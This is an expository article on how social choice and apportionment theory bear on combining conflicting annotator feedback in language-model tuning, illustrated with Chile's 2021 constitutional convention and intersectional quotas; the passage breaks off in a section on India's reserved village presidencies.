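# Aggregating conflicting feedback from overlapping groups into one AI model

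## Background: conflicting feedback, overlapping groups and where a model can represent them

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then tune it on judgments of its answers made by people called annotators, most often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators mostly agree on whether a sum is correct, but they often disagree on how a model should answer a question about immigration or about how strictly to bring up children. Tuning still has to produce one model from their conflicting judgments.

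*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a system's decisions affect more than one person, developers need a rule for reconciling different people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines social choice as the study of procedures that turn individual inputs, such as votes or rankings, into collective outputs. An axiom is a property required of such a procedure, for instance that it treat all voters alike. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no procedure can satisfy every axiom in a given set. The model for such theorems is Kenneth Arrow's of 1951, which shows that no method of combining the rankings of two or more people over three or more options satisfies all of five plausible-looking axioms. Each theorem of this kind holds for a particular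 kind of input and output, so its bearing on language models depends on what goes in and what comes out at each stage of tuning.

### From comparisons to a policy

In the standard version of RLHF, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out step by step, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers pool many such choices and fit a reward model to them: a function r that gives each response y to a prompt x a single score. The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

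P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60 of 100 annotators choose one response over another and there is nothing else to fit, that response gets a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance. The lead would be the same if all 100 annotators were equally unsure and each chose that response 60% of the time. The formula does not include who made each choice, so the scores do not distinguish a firm disagreement between two groups from a doubt that everyone shares. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) accordingly treats training losses as implicit aggregation rules.

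Developers then adjust the language model itself so that its responses earn high scores. The tuned model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability, for each prompt. A reward model is a fallible guide to text unlike the text it learned from, so the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

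Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this step, and E is the average over prompts and π's responses to them. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀ (Halpern and colleagues write it as 1/β).

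If the policy can take any form, the best one is exactly proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). Suppose the two responses above are equally likely in the starting model and the first has a reward 0.41 higher. The tuned policy then gives the first response 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% of the time at λ = 0.1. The developers choose λ, which the annotators never see, and it determines how far the policy turns a modest majority into near certainty.

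One variant of RLHF, direct preference optimization, tunes the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe it as a recasting of RLHF. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set a fixed limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it. They also distinguish lotteries from policies, which is important when there are different groups of users. A lottery is one fixed probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the same for every user, whereas a policy may use different lotteries for different users.

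### Groups, intersections and a running example

A group consists of people who share one attribute, such as being young or living in a city. Groups overlap when one person can belong to several. An intersection consists of people who share a full combination of attributes, such as being young and living in a city. A group's marginal share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, regardless of other attributes.

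Consider a small population, one prompt, and four possible answers, A, B, C and D.

| Intersection | Share of population | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 40% | A | B | C | D |
| Old rural | 30% | B | C | D | A |
| Old urban | 20% | C | B | A | D |
| Young rural | 10% | D | B | A | C |

The marginal shares are 50% young and 50% old, and 60% urban and 40% rural. They add up to 200% because everyone counts once by age and once by place. They don't determine the table, because a population with 30% young urban, 20% young rural, 30% old urban and 20% old rural people has the same marginal shares.

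*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes populations in this format, as rankings with the share of people who hold each one. The social choice term for this is a profile. Comparison probabilities can be calculated directly from a profile. Only young urban people prefer A to B, so a person drawn at random picks B with probability 60%, as worked out above.

Young people don't all share one ranking here, and neither do rural people. Four in five young people put A first and the rest put D first, while three quarters of rural people put B first and the rest put D first. People in the same intersection of age and place do share a ranking. This simplification makes any method that relies on demographic categories look better than it should, because real people of the same age and place also disagree.

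The example also makes the problem easier by supplying the shares of the intersections. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) notes that official statistics, including those of the US Census Bureau, mostly cover one dimension at a time. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), on drawing citizens' panels by lot, adds that the population share of a complex intersection is often unknown and that there are too many intersections to set a quota for each. K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K patterns of membership, so ten yes-or-no attributes can yield 1,024. Researchers still want representation across combinations, which *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) defines as intersectional representation, even where no one can explicitly guarantee every combination.

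### Where representation can happen

An elected assembly represents groups through its seats, even when those seats must match party, district and gender all at once. When tuning a language model, developers can represent groups in at least six places, and two people who both want a "representative" model may have different places in mind.

| Place | What plays the part of a seat | A 40% share for young urban people |
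|---|---|---|
| Who annotates | One annotator's place in the pool | 40 of 100 annotators are young and urban |
| The reward function | The weight of one person's comparisons in the fit | Their comparisons carry 40% of the total weight |
| A committee of reward functions | One reward function | 4 functions in 10 score A highest |
| The mix of answers one policy gives | A slice of probability | A comes up 40% of the time |
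| A policy that adapts to the user | The lottery that one user receives | 40% of users receive a lottery chosen for young urban people |
| The content of a single answer | One item or passage in the text | 4 points in 10 come from their view |

The annotator pool is the most similar to the assembly, because its seats are filled by people, who each bring all their attributes with them. One young rural annotator fills both a young place and a rural place. Conitzer and colleagues separate the question of which humans judge from the question of how to combine their judgments. For the first, they suggest borrowing selection methods from citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects elect representatives. Just counting annotators may be too crude, though, because one who compares 500 pairs has ten times as much weight in the pooled data as one who compares 50.

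A single reward function cannot be divided among groups. It gives B one score for both young and old, and each group influences that score only through its comparisons. How the comparisons affect the score depends on the rule implicit in the fit, which is close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. Halpern and colleagues caution that a reward model with desirable properties need not lead to a policy that has them. The jump from 60% to 98% above is a small example.

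With a committee of reward functions, we can again count how many favour each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that, for every pair of responses, the fraction of functions that favour one of them should match the fraction of annotators who do. In the running example, six functions in ten would have to score B above A. But each function leads to its own policy, and the system still has to reply to the user. It can draw one of the policies at random, pick the one that suits the user, show several outputs side by side or merge them into one statement. The conflict therefore still has to be handled in one of the last three places in the table.

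*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as the population would. Kim and colleagues check a policy in a similar way, by comparing the probability of each answer with the share of people who rank it first, which in the table means 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. These proportions appear only over many conversations. A young rural person who asks once gets a single answer, with a 10% chance that it is D.

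Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer faithfully from a given perspective. A system with user accounts can also adapt without being asked, using each user's custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations. Groups then don't have to share one lottery, because every user gets a whole one. But if the developers tune one lottery for the young and another for rural people, a young rural user belongs to both groups and, as Brodkey and colleagues observe, can receive only one lottery. Tuning a separate lottery for every intersection removes this conflict, but it can mean up to 2^K learning problems, each with fewer comparisons to learn from.

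Overton pluralism requires a single answer to cover all reasonable opinions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. Conitzer and colleagues suggest doing this with voting rules that elect several winners, which the model would then list as bullet points. Overton pluralism requires only that each reasonable view appear, so D could take up as much room as A, while a rule that elects several answers can give more of the list to views with more supporters.

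### Three meanings of fair treatment

In its simplest sense, fair treatment means a proportional share of outputs, so a group that makes up 10% of the population should account for 10% of whatever is handed out. Anyone can check this by counting if it is clear which group each item belongs to. That is clear for annotators, but an answer has no age or address. The usual solution is to credit each answer to the people who like it best, so that A and D count as young people's answers and A and C as urban people's. A then counts towards two groups. This method also ignores every preference below first place, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge of their own measure, so it misses that young rural people would be fairly content with B.

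A voter's share of influence is their share of power over the result, which can differ from their welfare, measured here by how many of the elected members they approve. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) shows the difference with an election in which six voters fill twelve seats and may approve as many candidates as they like. The first three voters approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate of their own. Each of the other three approves three candidates whom nobody else supports. If every voter gets enough play money to pay for two seats, the first three can split the price of their common candidates, which costs each of them one seat's worth, and spend the rest on their own candidates, buying six seats in total. The other three voters buy two seats each. Everyone has had equal power, yet the first three voters end up with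 four approved members each and the others with two, because the first three shared the price of the candidates they agreed on.

Someone who cares about the level of welfare would instead seat the three common candidates and all nine of the other voters' candidates, which gives every voter three approved members. The total number of approvals is 18 under both committees. But under this one, half of the electorate determines only three of the twelve seats, while the other half determines nine, more than its proportional share of six. Edvard Phragmén's voting rule of 1894 selects the first committee, and Thorvald Thiele's rule of 1895 selects the second.

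These are criteria for judging an outcome, and a method built for one may satisfy another. For example, Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, takes Thiele's welfare score, subtracts a fixed penalty for each seat filled and allows seats to stay empty. Voters with equal budgets could have paid for the resulting committees. Influence is closely related to equality of resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources* (2022) applies this idea to residents who vote on how to spend public money, and measures how resources are distributed among them rather than how satisfied they are.

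Measuring a language model's effect on welfare requires utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values each answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's welfare as the utility the model yields beyond a random choice between two options, and the population's welfare as a weighted sum of individual welfare. Brodkey and colleagues average utility within each group and compare the result with the best that any one fixed lottery could do for that group. When groups overlap, a group's average can hide poor results for people in a particular overlap. In the running example, four fifths of young people live in cities, so a policy could serve young people well on average while serving young rural people badly.

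Rankings do not supply these numbers. The table shows that B is the second choice of young urban people but not whether it is a close second, so any welfare figure for this population needs a further assumption about how far apart the ranked options are. A policy that always answers B fails 70% of the population by share of outputs, because they never see their favourite. Its welfare may be excellent, since B is everyone's first or second choice, or poor, if young urban people find B barely better than D. The answers alone also do not show how much influence each group had. The policy might give B because it was a compromise among people with equal power, or because old rural people had filled the annotator pool.

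## Seats by party, district and gender: Chile's Constitutional Convention

In May 2021 Chileans elected a convention to draft a new constitution. Its membership had to match the votes for each political list, each district's legal number of seats, and an equal split between women and men. Each member counted towards a list, a district and a gender at once. The ballots also gave a count of the support for every combination of these attributes, which developers of language models usually lack. The election is therefore a good test of how closely a fixed number of seats can represent overlapping groups in proportion.

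### Scaling votes and rounding them

Apportionment is hard even with one attribute, because seats are indivisible. *Multidimensional political apportionment* (Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo, 2022) gives an example with ten seats and three parties, which win 129, 102 and 69 votes. Exact proportionality would give them 4.3, 3.4 and 2.3 seats. Rounding each number to the nearest whole gives 4, 3 and 2, which leaves one seat empty.

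A divisor method multiplies every party's votes by the same number, rounds the results by a fixed rule, and adjusts the multiplier until the seats add up to the required total. The D'Hondt method, which Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1792, always rounds down. With a multiplier of 0.039, the votes become 5.03, 3.98 and 2.69, so the parties get 5, 3 and 2 seats. The Webster or Sainte-Laguë method rounds to the nearest whole number. With a multiplier of 0.0347, the same votes become 4.48, 3.54 and 2.39, so the parties get 4, 4 and 2 seats, and the last seat goes to the second party instead of the first.

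Michel Balinski and Gabrielle Demange extended divisor methods to two attributes in 1989. Their biproportional method uses one multiplier for each party and one for each district. Suppose the 300 votes above come from two districts with five seats each, and the parties must still get 5, 3 and 2 seats.

| | District 1 (multiplier 0.5) | District 2 (multiplier 1) | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 (multiplier 0.07) | 84 votes → 2.94 → 2 seats | 45 votes → 3.15 → 3 seats | 5 |
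| Party 2 (multiplier 0.06) | 69 votes → 2.07 → 2 seats | 33 votes → 1.98 → 1 seat | 3 |
| Party 3 (multiplier 0.07) | 42 votes → 1.47 → 1 seat | 27 votes → 1.89 → 1 seat | 2 |
| Total seats | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Every total is right, but Party 1 gets fewer seats for its 84 votes in District 1 than for its 45 votes in District 2. Voters in District 1 cast almost twice as many votes for the same number of seats, so each vote there counts for less. With two attributes, a table like this always exists if every cell has at least one vote. Zurich and several other Swiss cantons elect their parliaments this way.

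### The fair share for any number of attributes

Without rounding, the same idea works for any number of attributes. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*, define the fair share as the table that meets every required total and in which each cell equals its votes times one multiplier per attribute value. For three attributes:

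seats(party, district, gender) = votes(party, district, gender) × λ(party) × λ(district) × λ(gender)

The result is a three-dimensional table, or tensor, whose entries may be fractions. It exists and is unique when every cell has some votes.

In the running example, the fair share of a ten-person panel is 4 young urban, 3 old rural, 2 old urban and 1 young rural person. Suppose the organisers want five urban and five rural members, and also five young and five old. The fair share becomes 3.55 young urban, 3.55 old rural, 1.45 old urban and 1.45 young rural people. The multipliers change the size of each group but preserve the association between age and place. In both cases, the young urban share times the old rural share is six times the product of the other two. The biproportional version of D'Hondt rounds the new shares to 4, 4, 1 and 1.

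Three axioms single out the fair share among all ways of filling in the table:

- Exactness: if multiplying the whole table of votes by one number meets every total, the method returns that table.
- Consistency: any block of a solution, such as two of the districts, also solves the smaller problem of dividing the seats that fell to that block. Replacing the block with another solution of the smaller problem gives another solution of the whole.
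- Homogeneity: two districts with the same number of seats and the same pattern of votes get the same seats in every cell.

Balinski and Demange proved this for two attributes, and Cembrano and colleagues extended the proof to any number. The theorem requires homogeneity to apply even when one district cast, say, twice as many votes as the other in every cell. The 2024 paper states the axiom only for identical votes, but its proof relies on the broader version. Under the narrower version, a method that multiplied each cell by a sum of adjustments, instead of a product, would also satisfy the axioms.

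The proof first shows that, under consistency and homogeneity, multiplying all the votes of a district, party or gender by a constant does not change the result. We can therefore apply the fair-share multipliers to the votes in advance. The resulting table already meets every total, so by exactness it is the only possible answer.

### Why whole seats can fail with three attributes

With three attributes, it may be impossible to round proportionally and still meet every total. Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo prove this in *Multidimensional Apportionment through Discrepancy Theory*, a longer version of the 2022 paper. Their example has ten seats, two parties, two districts and two genders, and each party, district and gender must get exactly five seats.

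| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1, women | 81 votes → 2 | 40 votes → 1.50 |
| Party 2, women | 50 votes → 1.22 | 54 votes → 2 |
| Party 1, men | 66 votes → 1.64 | 53 votes → 2 |
| Party 2, men | 81 votes → 2 | 48 votes → 1.79 |

The numbers after the arrows are the votes scaled by the only multipliers that could work under D'Hondt rounding. Four cells fall between 1 and 2, so they get one seat each. The other four are exactly 2, where the rule allows either one seat or two.

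Each party, district and gender contains two of these tied cells and two ordinary ones. The ordinary cells supply two of its five seats, so the tied cells must supply the other three, with one getting two seats and the other getting one. But any two of the four tied cells share a party, district or gender, so no two can get the same number of seats. This is impossible, because there are four tied cells and each must get either one or two seats.

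In this election, 104 whole-number tables meet all six totals, but none is proportional, whether fractions are rounded down or to the nearest whole number. This problem cannot arise with only two attributes, because the tied cells form chains that alternate between rows and columns, and rounding them alternately up and down preserves every total.

Cembrano and colleagues also showed in 2022 that deciding whether a given election has a solution is NP-complete for three or more attributes, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. They translated a known hard problem into an election. The problem is to choose triples from a permitted list, each with one item of each of three types, so that every item is used exactly once. In the election, each permitted triple gets one vote and each item gets one seat, so a proportional table is exactly such a choice of triples. The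 difficulty comes from attributes with many values, since an efficient algorithm exists if the number of parties, districts and genders stays below a fixed limit.

### Allowing the totals to miss by a seat

The same paper repairs the method by letting totals deviate slightly. Suppose the total for each value of attribute i may miss its target by up to aᵢ seats. With d attributes, a proportional whole-number table exists whenever

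1/(a₁ + 2) + 1/(a₂ + 2) + … + 1/(a_d + 2) ≤ 1

This requires a mild condition, which holds if every cell has some votes. For two attributes, a₁ = a₂ = 0 gives ½ + ½ = 1, so every total can be met exactly. For three attributes, allowing a miss of one seat each gives ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1. Allowing misses of 0, 1 and 4 seats, or of 0, 2 and 2, also works.

The formula comes from a counting argument. The algorithm starts with the best fractional table and rounds its cells to whole numbers in stages. It enforces a group's total only while at least aᵢ + 2 of that group's cells are still fractional. If F cells are fractional, attribute i has at most F/(aᵢ + 2) groups whose totals are still enforced. Under the condition, the enforced totals never outnumber the fractional cells, so the algorithm can always make at least one more cell whole. (If the numbers are equal, some of the totals are redundant.) Once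 a group has no more than aᵢ + 1 fractional cells, rounding them changes its total by less than aᵢ + 1 seats. Totals are whole numbers, so the miss is at most aᵢ. The result stays proportional because every fractional cell in the starting table is a tie that can be rounded either way.

In the counterexample, each group has only two tied cells, so the algorithm can settle the ties in any way without missing a group's target by more than the one seat allowed. If both of the women's tied cells get two seats and both of the men's get one, the convention has six women and four men, while each party and district still has exactly five seats. The 2022 theorem permits this outcome. It also permits giving all four tied cells two seats, which gives every group six seats and increases the convention to twelve members.

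With d attributes, a miss of d − 2 seats in each is always enough, whatever the size of the assembly. There is also a limit on how unevenly the misses can be spread. Cembrano and colleagues construct elections of any even size in which meeting the party and district totals exactly forces a proportional method to give every seat to the same gender. No fixed tolerance for gender is therefore always enough when the other two totals must be exact. In 2022 it was still unknown whether misses of 0, 1 and 1 are always enough.

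*Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets* (Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo, 2025) keeps the condition on group totals and also limits how far the size of the whole assembly can be from its target. If S is the sum on the left of the formula, the difference is at most 1/(1 − S) − 2 seats, rounded up. Allowing misses of up to two seats in each of three attributes gives S = ¾, so the assembly is at most two seats too large or too small. Allowing misses of 1, 2 and 4 gives the same limit. When S = 1 this limit disappears, but an attribute with few values can provide another. If each of two genders has a fixed target and misses it by at most one seat, the assembly is within two seats of its target size. The assembly in the example reaches that limit, with twelve seats instead of ten.

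### The 2021 election

Chile's convention had 155 seats. Seventeen were reserved for ten Indigenous peoples, who chose their members in a parallel election. That election did not record party or district in a way that would let ethnicity serve as a fourth attribute, so the researchers compared methods on the other 138 seats. Seventy lists and more than 1,300 candidates competed for those 138 seats in 28 districts of three to eight seats, and each voter could choose one candidate.

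The official method handled each district separately. It divided the district's seats among the lists by D'Hondt, then among the parties within each list, and provisionally elected the candidates with the most votes. If one gender had too many seats, its elected candidate with the fewest votes was replaced by the most popular unelected candidate of the other gender from the same party or, if the party had none, from the same list. The replacements continued until the district was balanced.

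The three-way method instead sets each list's national total by D'Hondt, takes the district totals from the law and aims to give each gender half of the seats. It then looks for a proportional table that meets the list and district totals and comes as close as possible to the gender target. In 2024 Cembrano and colleagues also tested versions that exclude lists with less than 3% of the vote, guarantee a seat to the candidate with the most votes in each district, or do both. The distances below are Gallagher indices, which measure how far the seats are from the fair share, and lower values are better.

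| Method | National distance (lists) | Average district distance (lists) | Distance over all three attributes | Average votes per elected member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official method | 4.6% | 14.5% | 3.9% | 14,126 |
| Three-way | 1.8% | 18.5% | 3.6% | 14,048 |
| Three-way, 3% threshold | 3.8% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 13,848 |
| Three-way, district winners | 1.3% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 14,406 |
| Three-way, both | 2.9% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 14,198 |

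The rounding problem hardly mattered in practice. The three-way method met every total exactly, with 69 women and 69 men, and so did the version with guaranteed district winners. The two versions with a threshold missed the gender target by one seat. In simulated elections with four different vote distributions, most runs met every total exactly. The rest almost always had to miss the gender target by one seat, and very rarely by two or three, but they always met the list and district totals.

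The choice between national and local proportionality mattered much more. Under the official method, the list with the sixth most votes, nearly 4% of the total, won no seats because its support was spread across districts. The three-way method gives it five. The largest list, an alliance of right-wing parties, drops from 37 seats to 33. But achieving national proportionality means that some lists lose local seats. In District 3, which had four seats, the list that came first with about 25% of the vote gets none under the three-way method, while a list with about 8% gets one.

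The same trade-off applies to gender. The official method produced 70 men and 68 women, and its average imbalance within a district was half a seat, compared with 1.79 seats for the three-way method. In the worst case, though, these local imbalances could have added up to a national gap of 14 seats.

The two methods also respond differently to small changes in the vote. In 2022 Cembrano and colleagues multiplied each candidate's votes by random factors with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, 0.68 seats changed lists nationally under the three-way method, compared with 2.37 under the official one. When changes were counted district by district, more seats moved under the three-way method (5.36) than under the official one (3.28).

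Over all three attributes together, the five methods are within 0.3 percentage points of each other, and these numbers don't establish that any one method is better overall. Because the convention was drafting a national constitution, there is good reason to care most about national proportionality, as the 2022 paper suggests, but voters in District 3 could reasonably object. Guaranteeing seats to district winners partly addresses their objection, and in this election it also brought the lists' national seat shares closer to their vote shares.

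### From seats to annotators and probabilities

These papers do not discuss language models, so applying their results to tuning is an inference. The 2024 paper comes closest, noting that choosing people for a poll in proportion to several demographic features is a whole-number problem of the same kind, and so is choosing a panel of annotators. For twelve annotators from the running example, D'Hondt gives totals of 6 young, 6 old, 7 urban and 5 rural. The biproportional method then gives a panel of 5 young urban, 4 old rural, 2 old urban people and 1 young rural person. A panel that matches the totals always exists for age and place alone, but if the developers add gender, they may have to accept a total that is off by one.

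This is a minor concern for a large panel. Even with ten attributes, the theorem guarantees a panel in which each total is within eight people of its target, which is less than one percentage point in a panel of 1,000. But in a committee of ten reward models, missing by one seat is an error of ten percentage points.

Missing data is likely to be a bigger obstacle than rounding, because the method needs a number for every cell. Correct totals also don't ensure that every cell has a member. The researchers' simulations used 28 districts, 22 lists and two genders, or 1,232 cells, so with only 138 seats, at least 1,094 cells had to be empty.

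When developers fit a reward model, they can give a person's comparisons a fractional weight, so they could set it by the fair share without rounding. These weights would balance how much each group contributes to the fit. Statisticians have used the same kind of scaling to adjust tables of counts since at least 1940.

Probability is divisible too, so a policy can match a fair share exactly. If the developers wanted equal weight for urban and rural people, the policy could give A, B, C and D probabilities of 35.5%, 35.5%, 14.5% and 14.5%. The impossibility for three attributes does not apply, because a cell worth 1.5 seats in ten can have a probability of 15% instead of being rounded to one seat or two.

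Divisibility also removes one cause of the conflict between local and national proportionality. Chile's districts had so few seats that rounding distorted each result, and the distortions added up. If a policy's mix of answers exactly matches the people in each region, and the developer weights regions by population, the mix also matches the country as a whole. Weighting regions differently brings the conflict back, even without rounding. In Chile, a vote in some districts was worth more than five times as much as a vote in others. A developer who gives small regions extra weight so that their users are heard would face the same trade-off.

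## Quotas set on one attribute at a time

Suppose a tuned model answers the prompt in the running example with A 50% of the time, B 40%, C 10% and D never. If we credit each answer to the people who rank it first, young people get 50% of the answers and urban people get 60%, matching their shares of the population. But young rural people, who are a tenth of the population, get none. A developer who checked the model by age and by place separately would miss this.

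This policy is one of many that pass both checks. Start from the proportional policy and move t percentage points between the answers:

A = 40 + t, B = 30 + t, C = 20 − t, D = 10 − t

In each of the four groups, one answer gains t and another loses t (for young people, these are A and D), so no group's total share changes. Every probability stays at or above zero when t is between −30 and 10, so D can have any share from 0% to 40% while the quotas for age and place are still met.

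With more attributes, the marginal shares determine even less. For ten yes-or-no attributes, the marginal shares and the overall total give only 11 equations for the 1,024 intersections. Checking every pair of attributes isn't enough either. With three attributes, one can add t to each intersection whose members have an even number of the attributes, and subtract t from the others, without changing any two-way table. Each cell in a two-way table is the sum of one intersection that gained t and one that lost t.

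A group with a zero share of the outputs is not necessarily worse off. Compared with the proportional policy, young rural people get their first and last choices ten percentage points less often each, and their second and third choices ten points more often each. If each step in their ranking is worth the same to them, they are equally well off under both policies. The results below are mostly about shares rather than welfare.

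### Separate adjustments for each attribute

Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams prove in *Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities* that correcting representation on each attribute separately almost never corrects it at the intersections as well. In their model, an institution accepts a fixed fraction α of a large pool of applicants, each of whom has a score and a set of yes-or-no attributes. It adjusts the scores according to the attributes and accepts everyone whose adjusted score reaches a threshold.

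A policy is nonintersectional if it has one adjustment per attribute and combines them. If women get *a* extra points and black applicants get *b*, black women get *a* + *b*. An intersectional policy can give black women a different number. The theorem also covers adjustments that multiply scores or change them in more complicated ways, provided they preserve the order of scores, can turn any score into any other, and give the same result in whatever order the institution applies them. An outcome is representative if every intersection makes up the same share of accepted applicants as of the population.

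An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Ten percent of applicants are black, the rest are white, and each racial group is half women. Scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for white men, 0.25 for black men, and 0 for women of both races. The institution accepts half of all applicants.

For a representative outcome, the institution must accept half of each intersection, so the median adjusted score in each must equal the threshold. White men get no adjustment, which puts the threshold at 1. White women then need 1 extra point, and black men need 0.75. These requirements fix both adjustments. Black women receive both, for a total of 1.75 points, although they need only 1, and the institution has no other adjustment with which to correct this.

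More generally, let β be the score that the top fraction α of an intersection reaches. With additive adjustments, a representative outcome is possible only if

β(black women) + β(white men) = β(white women) + β(black men)

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.25. With n attributes, the institution can choose n adjustments and a threshold, but it has to satisfy 2^n conditions.

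"Almost never" here means that an arbitrarily small change in scores can break the equation in any population that satisfies it, while no sufficiently small change can make it hold in a population that violates it. This doesn't measure how far the outcome is from being representative. The paper proves that, in each failing population, all nonintersectional policies fall short of representation by at least some fixed amount, but that amount can be tiny. If race makes nearly the same difference to men's scores as to women's, separate adjustments for race and gender come close to working.

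In the example, quotas set on one attribute at a time miss their targets by a lot. The institution can match the population's shares of both groups exactly by adding 0.925 points for women and 0.375 for black applicants.

| Intersection | Acceptance rate without adjustments | Acceptance rate with adjustments | Final share of accepted applicants | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 42% | 37% | 3.7% | 5% |
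| Black women | 32% | 63% | 6.3% | 5% |
| White women | 32% | 49% | 43.7% | 45% |
| White men | 71% | 52% | 46.3% | 45% |

Black men were already underrepresented, and the policy makes this worse even though it gives them extra points. The larger bonus for women raises the threshold by about half a point, more than black men gain. A report that gave only totals by race and by gender would show perfectly proportional representation.

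As a remedy, Carvalho and colleagues propose accepting the top fraction α of each intersection separately. This requires a separate list for every intersection, which is easy for four intersections but not for 1,024. Partial remedies almost never produce a representative outcome, even if the adjustment for only one intersection is a combination of the adjustments for two others.

Separate adjustments for each attribute sometimes cannot even move every intersection in the right direction. This happens when people with both attributes and people with neither are overrepresented, while people with only one are underrepresented. The paper's example is the Dutch parliament of 2013, where white men and minority women had more than their share of seats, and white women and minority men had less. Minority women would receive both the bonus for women and the bonus for minorities. Parties with separate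 targets for women and minorities also have a reason to nominate minority women, who count towards both.

A similar problem arises when a developer reweights annotators. Suppose the pool is 35% young urban, 25% old rural, 25% old urban and 15% young rural, and its totals for age and for place match the population's. Weighting by age and by place then changes nothing, and young rural people still have one and a half times their share of the population. As with the fair share of Chile's seats, multipliers for single attributes preserve the pool's association between age and place. They can correct the intersections only if that association already matches the population's.

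### Institutions that count only marginal totals

*Diversity Preferences, Affirmative Action and Choice Rules* (Çelebi, 2023) studies institutions that are indifferent between any two selections with the same marginal totals, which count each attribute separately. Institutions' diversity reports often give only these totals. Apple's, for example, gave separate breakdowns by race and by gender. Google's instead gave the shares of men and women within each race.

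A proportional ten-person panel would have 4 young urban people, 3 old rural, 2 old urban and 1 young rural. An institution that sets quotas for age and location separately would be just as satisfied with 5 young urban people, 4 old rural, 1 old urban and no young rural, because both panels have 5 young, 5 old, 6 urban and 4 rural members. The two largest intersections can therefore gain seats at the expense of the two smallest without the institution seeing any change in its diversity.

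Çelebi proves that such preferences also make whether a person is chosen depend on who else is available. Suppose there are eight candidates, two each who are young and urban, young and rural, old and urban, and old and rural. The institution wants four people, half of them young and half of them urban. It can choose the two young urban and two old rural candidates. If the young urban candidates withdraw, the only balanced choice left is the two old urban and two young rural candidates, so the old rural candidates are no longer chosen, even though they are still available.

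Quotas set on one attribute at a time can violate the substitutes condition, under which anyone chosen from a large pool can still be chosen when other candidates withdraw. Economists rely on this condition to prove that stable matchings exist, for example between students and schools. The violation occurs whenever the institution counts only the total for each attribute separately and its ideal selection includes at least one person from every group. A developer who fills an annotator panel this way could have to dismiss some annotators because others have left.

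### Minimum numbers when evaluators are biased

Quotas can also improve the quality of a selection if evaluators undervalue some candidates. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* examines how much of the lost quality quotas can recover. In its model, an evaluator multiplies a candidate's true value by a factor below 1 for each disadvantaged group the candidate belongs to. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, someone in both groups appears to have 72% of their true value. With only one disadvantaged group, a suitable minimum number from that group recovers almost all the quality in a large pool. With two overlapping groups, no pair of minimums recovers all of it.

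Suppose the four intersections are equally large, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator selects half of the candidates. The best selection takes the top half of each intersection, with an average value of 0.75. In the limiting case, an extremely biased evaluator takes everyone who belongs to neither disadvantaged group, which fills half the places. The best pair of minimums then makes the evaluator fill the rest with the top third of each of the other three intersections. The average value is 2/3, or 8/9 of the best possible.

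Single-attribute minimums cause a smaller loss when the bias is milder. For the same equal-sized intersections, the paper's general theorem gives a lower bound on the loss that never exceeds 0.2%, although the actual loss can be larger.

Setting a minimum for each intersection close to its share of the pool recovers nearly all the quality when the pool is large. These minimums work for any degree of bias, so whoever sets them does not need to measure it. But the model assumes that true values have the same distribution in every intersection, which is why a proportional selection is also the best one. If the distributions differ, representation and quality can conflict.

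Carvalho and colleagues point out that a different single-attribute policy succeeds in this model. Since the biases multiply, dividing a candidate's score by the bias factor for each of their groups removes the biases completely. But the institution would have to know the factors, and the correction would fail if people in both groups faced an additional bias.

### Reserved village presidencies in India

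India provides evidence on quotas for one attribute and for two. Since 1993, the law has reserved some village council presidencies for particular groups. According to Ideas for India, a third of presidencies are for women, and others are for disadvantaged castes and tribes in proportion to their share of each state's population. The tribes are Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution recognises as historically excluded Indigenous groups. Some presidencies are reserved by both sex and tribe, so only a woman from a Scheduled Tribe can hold them.

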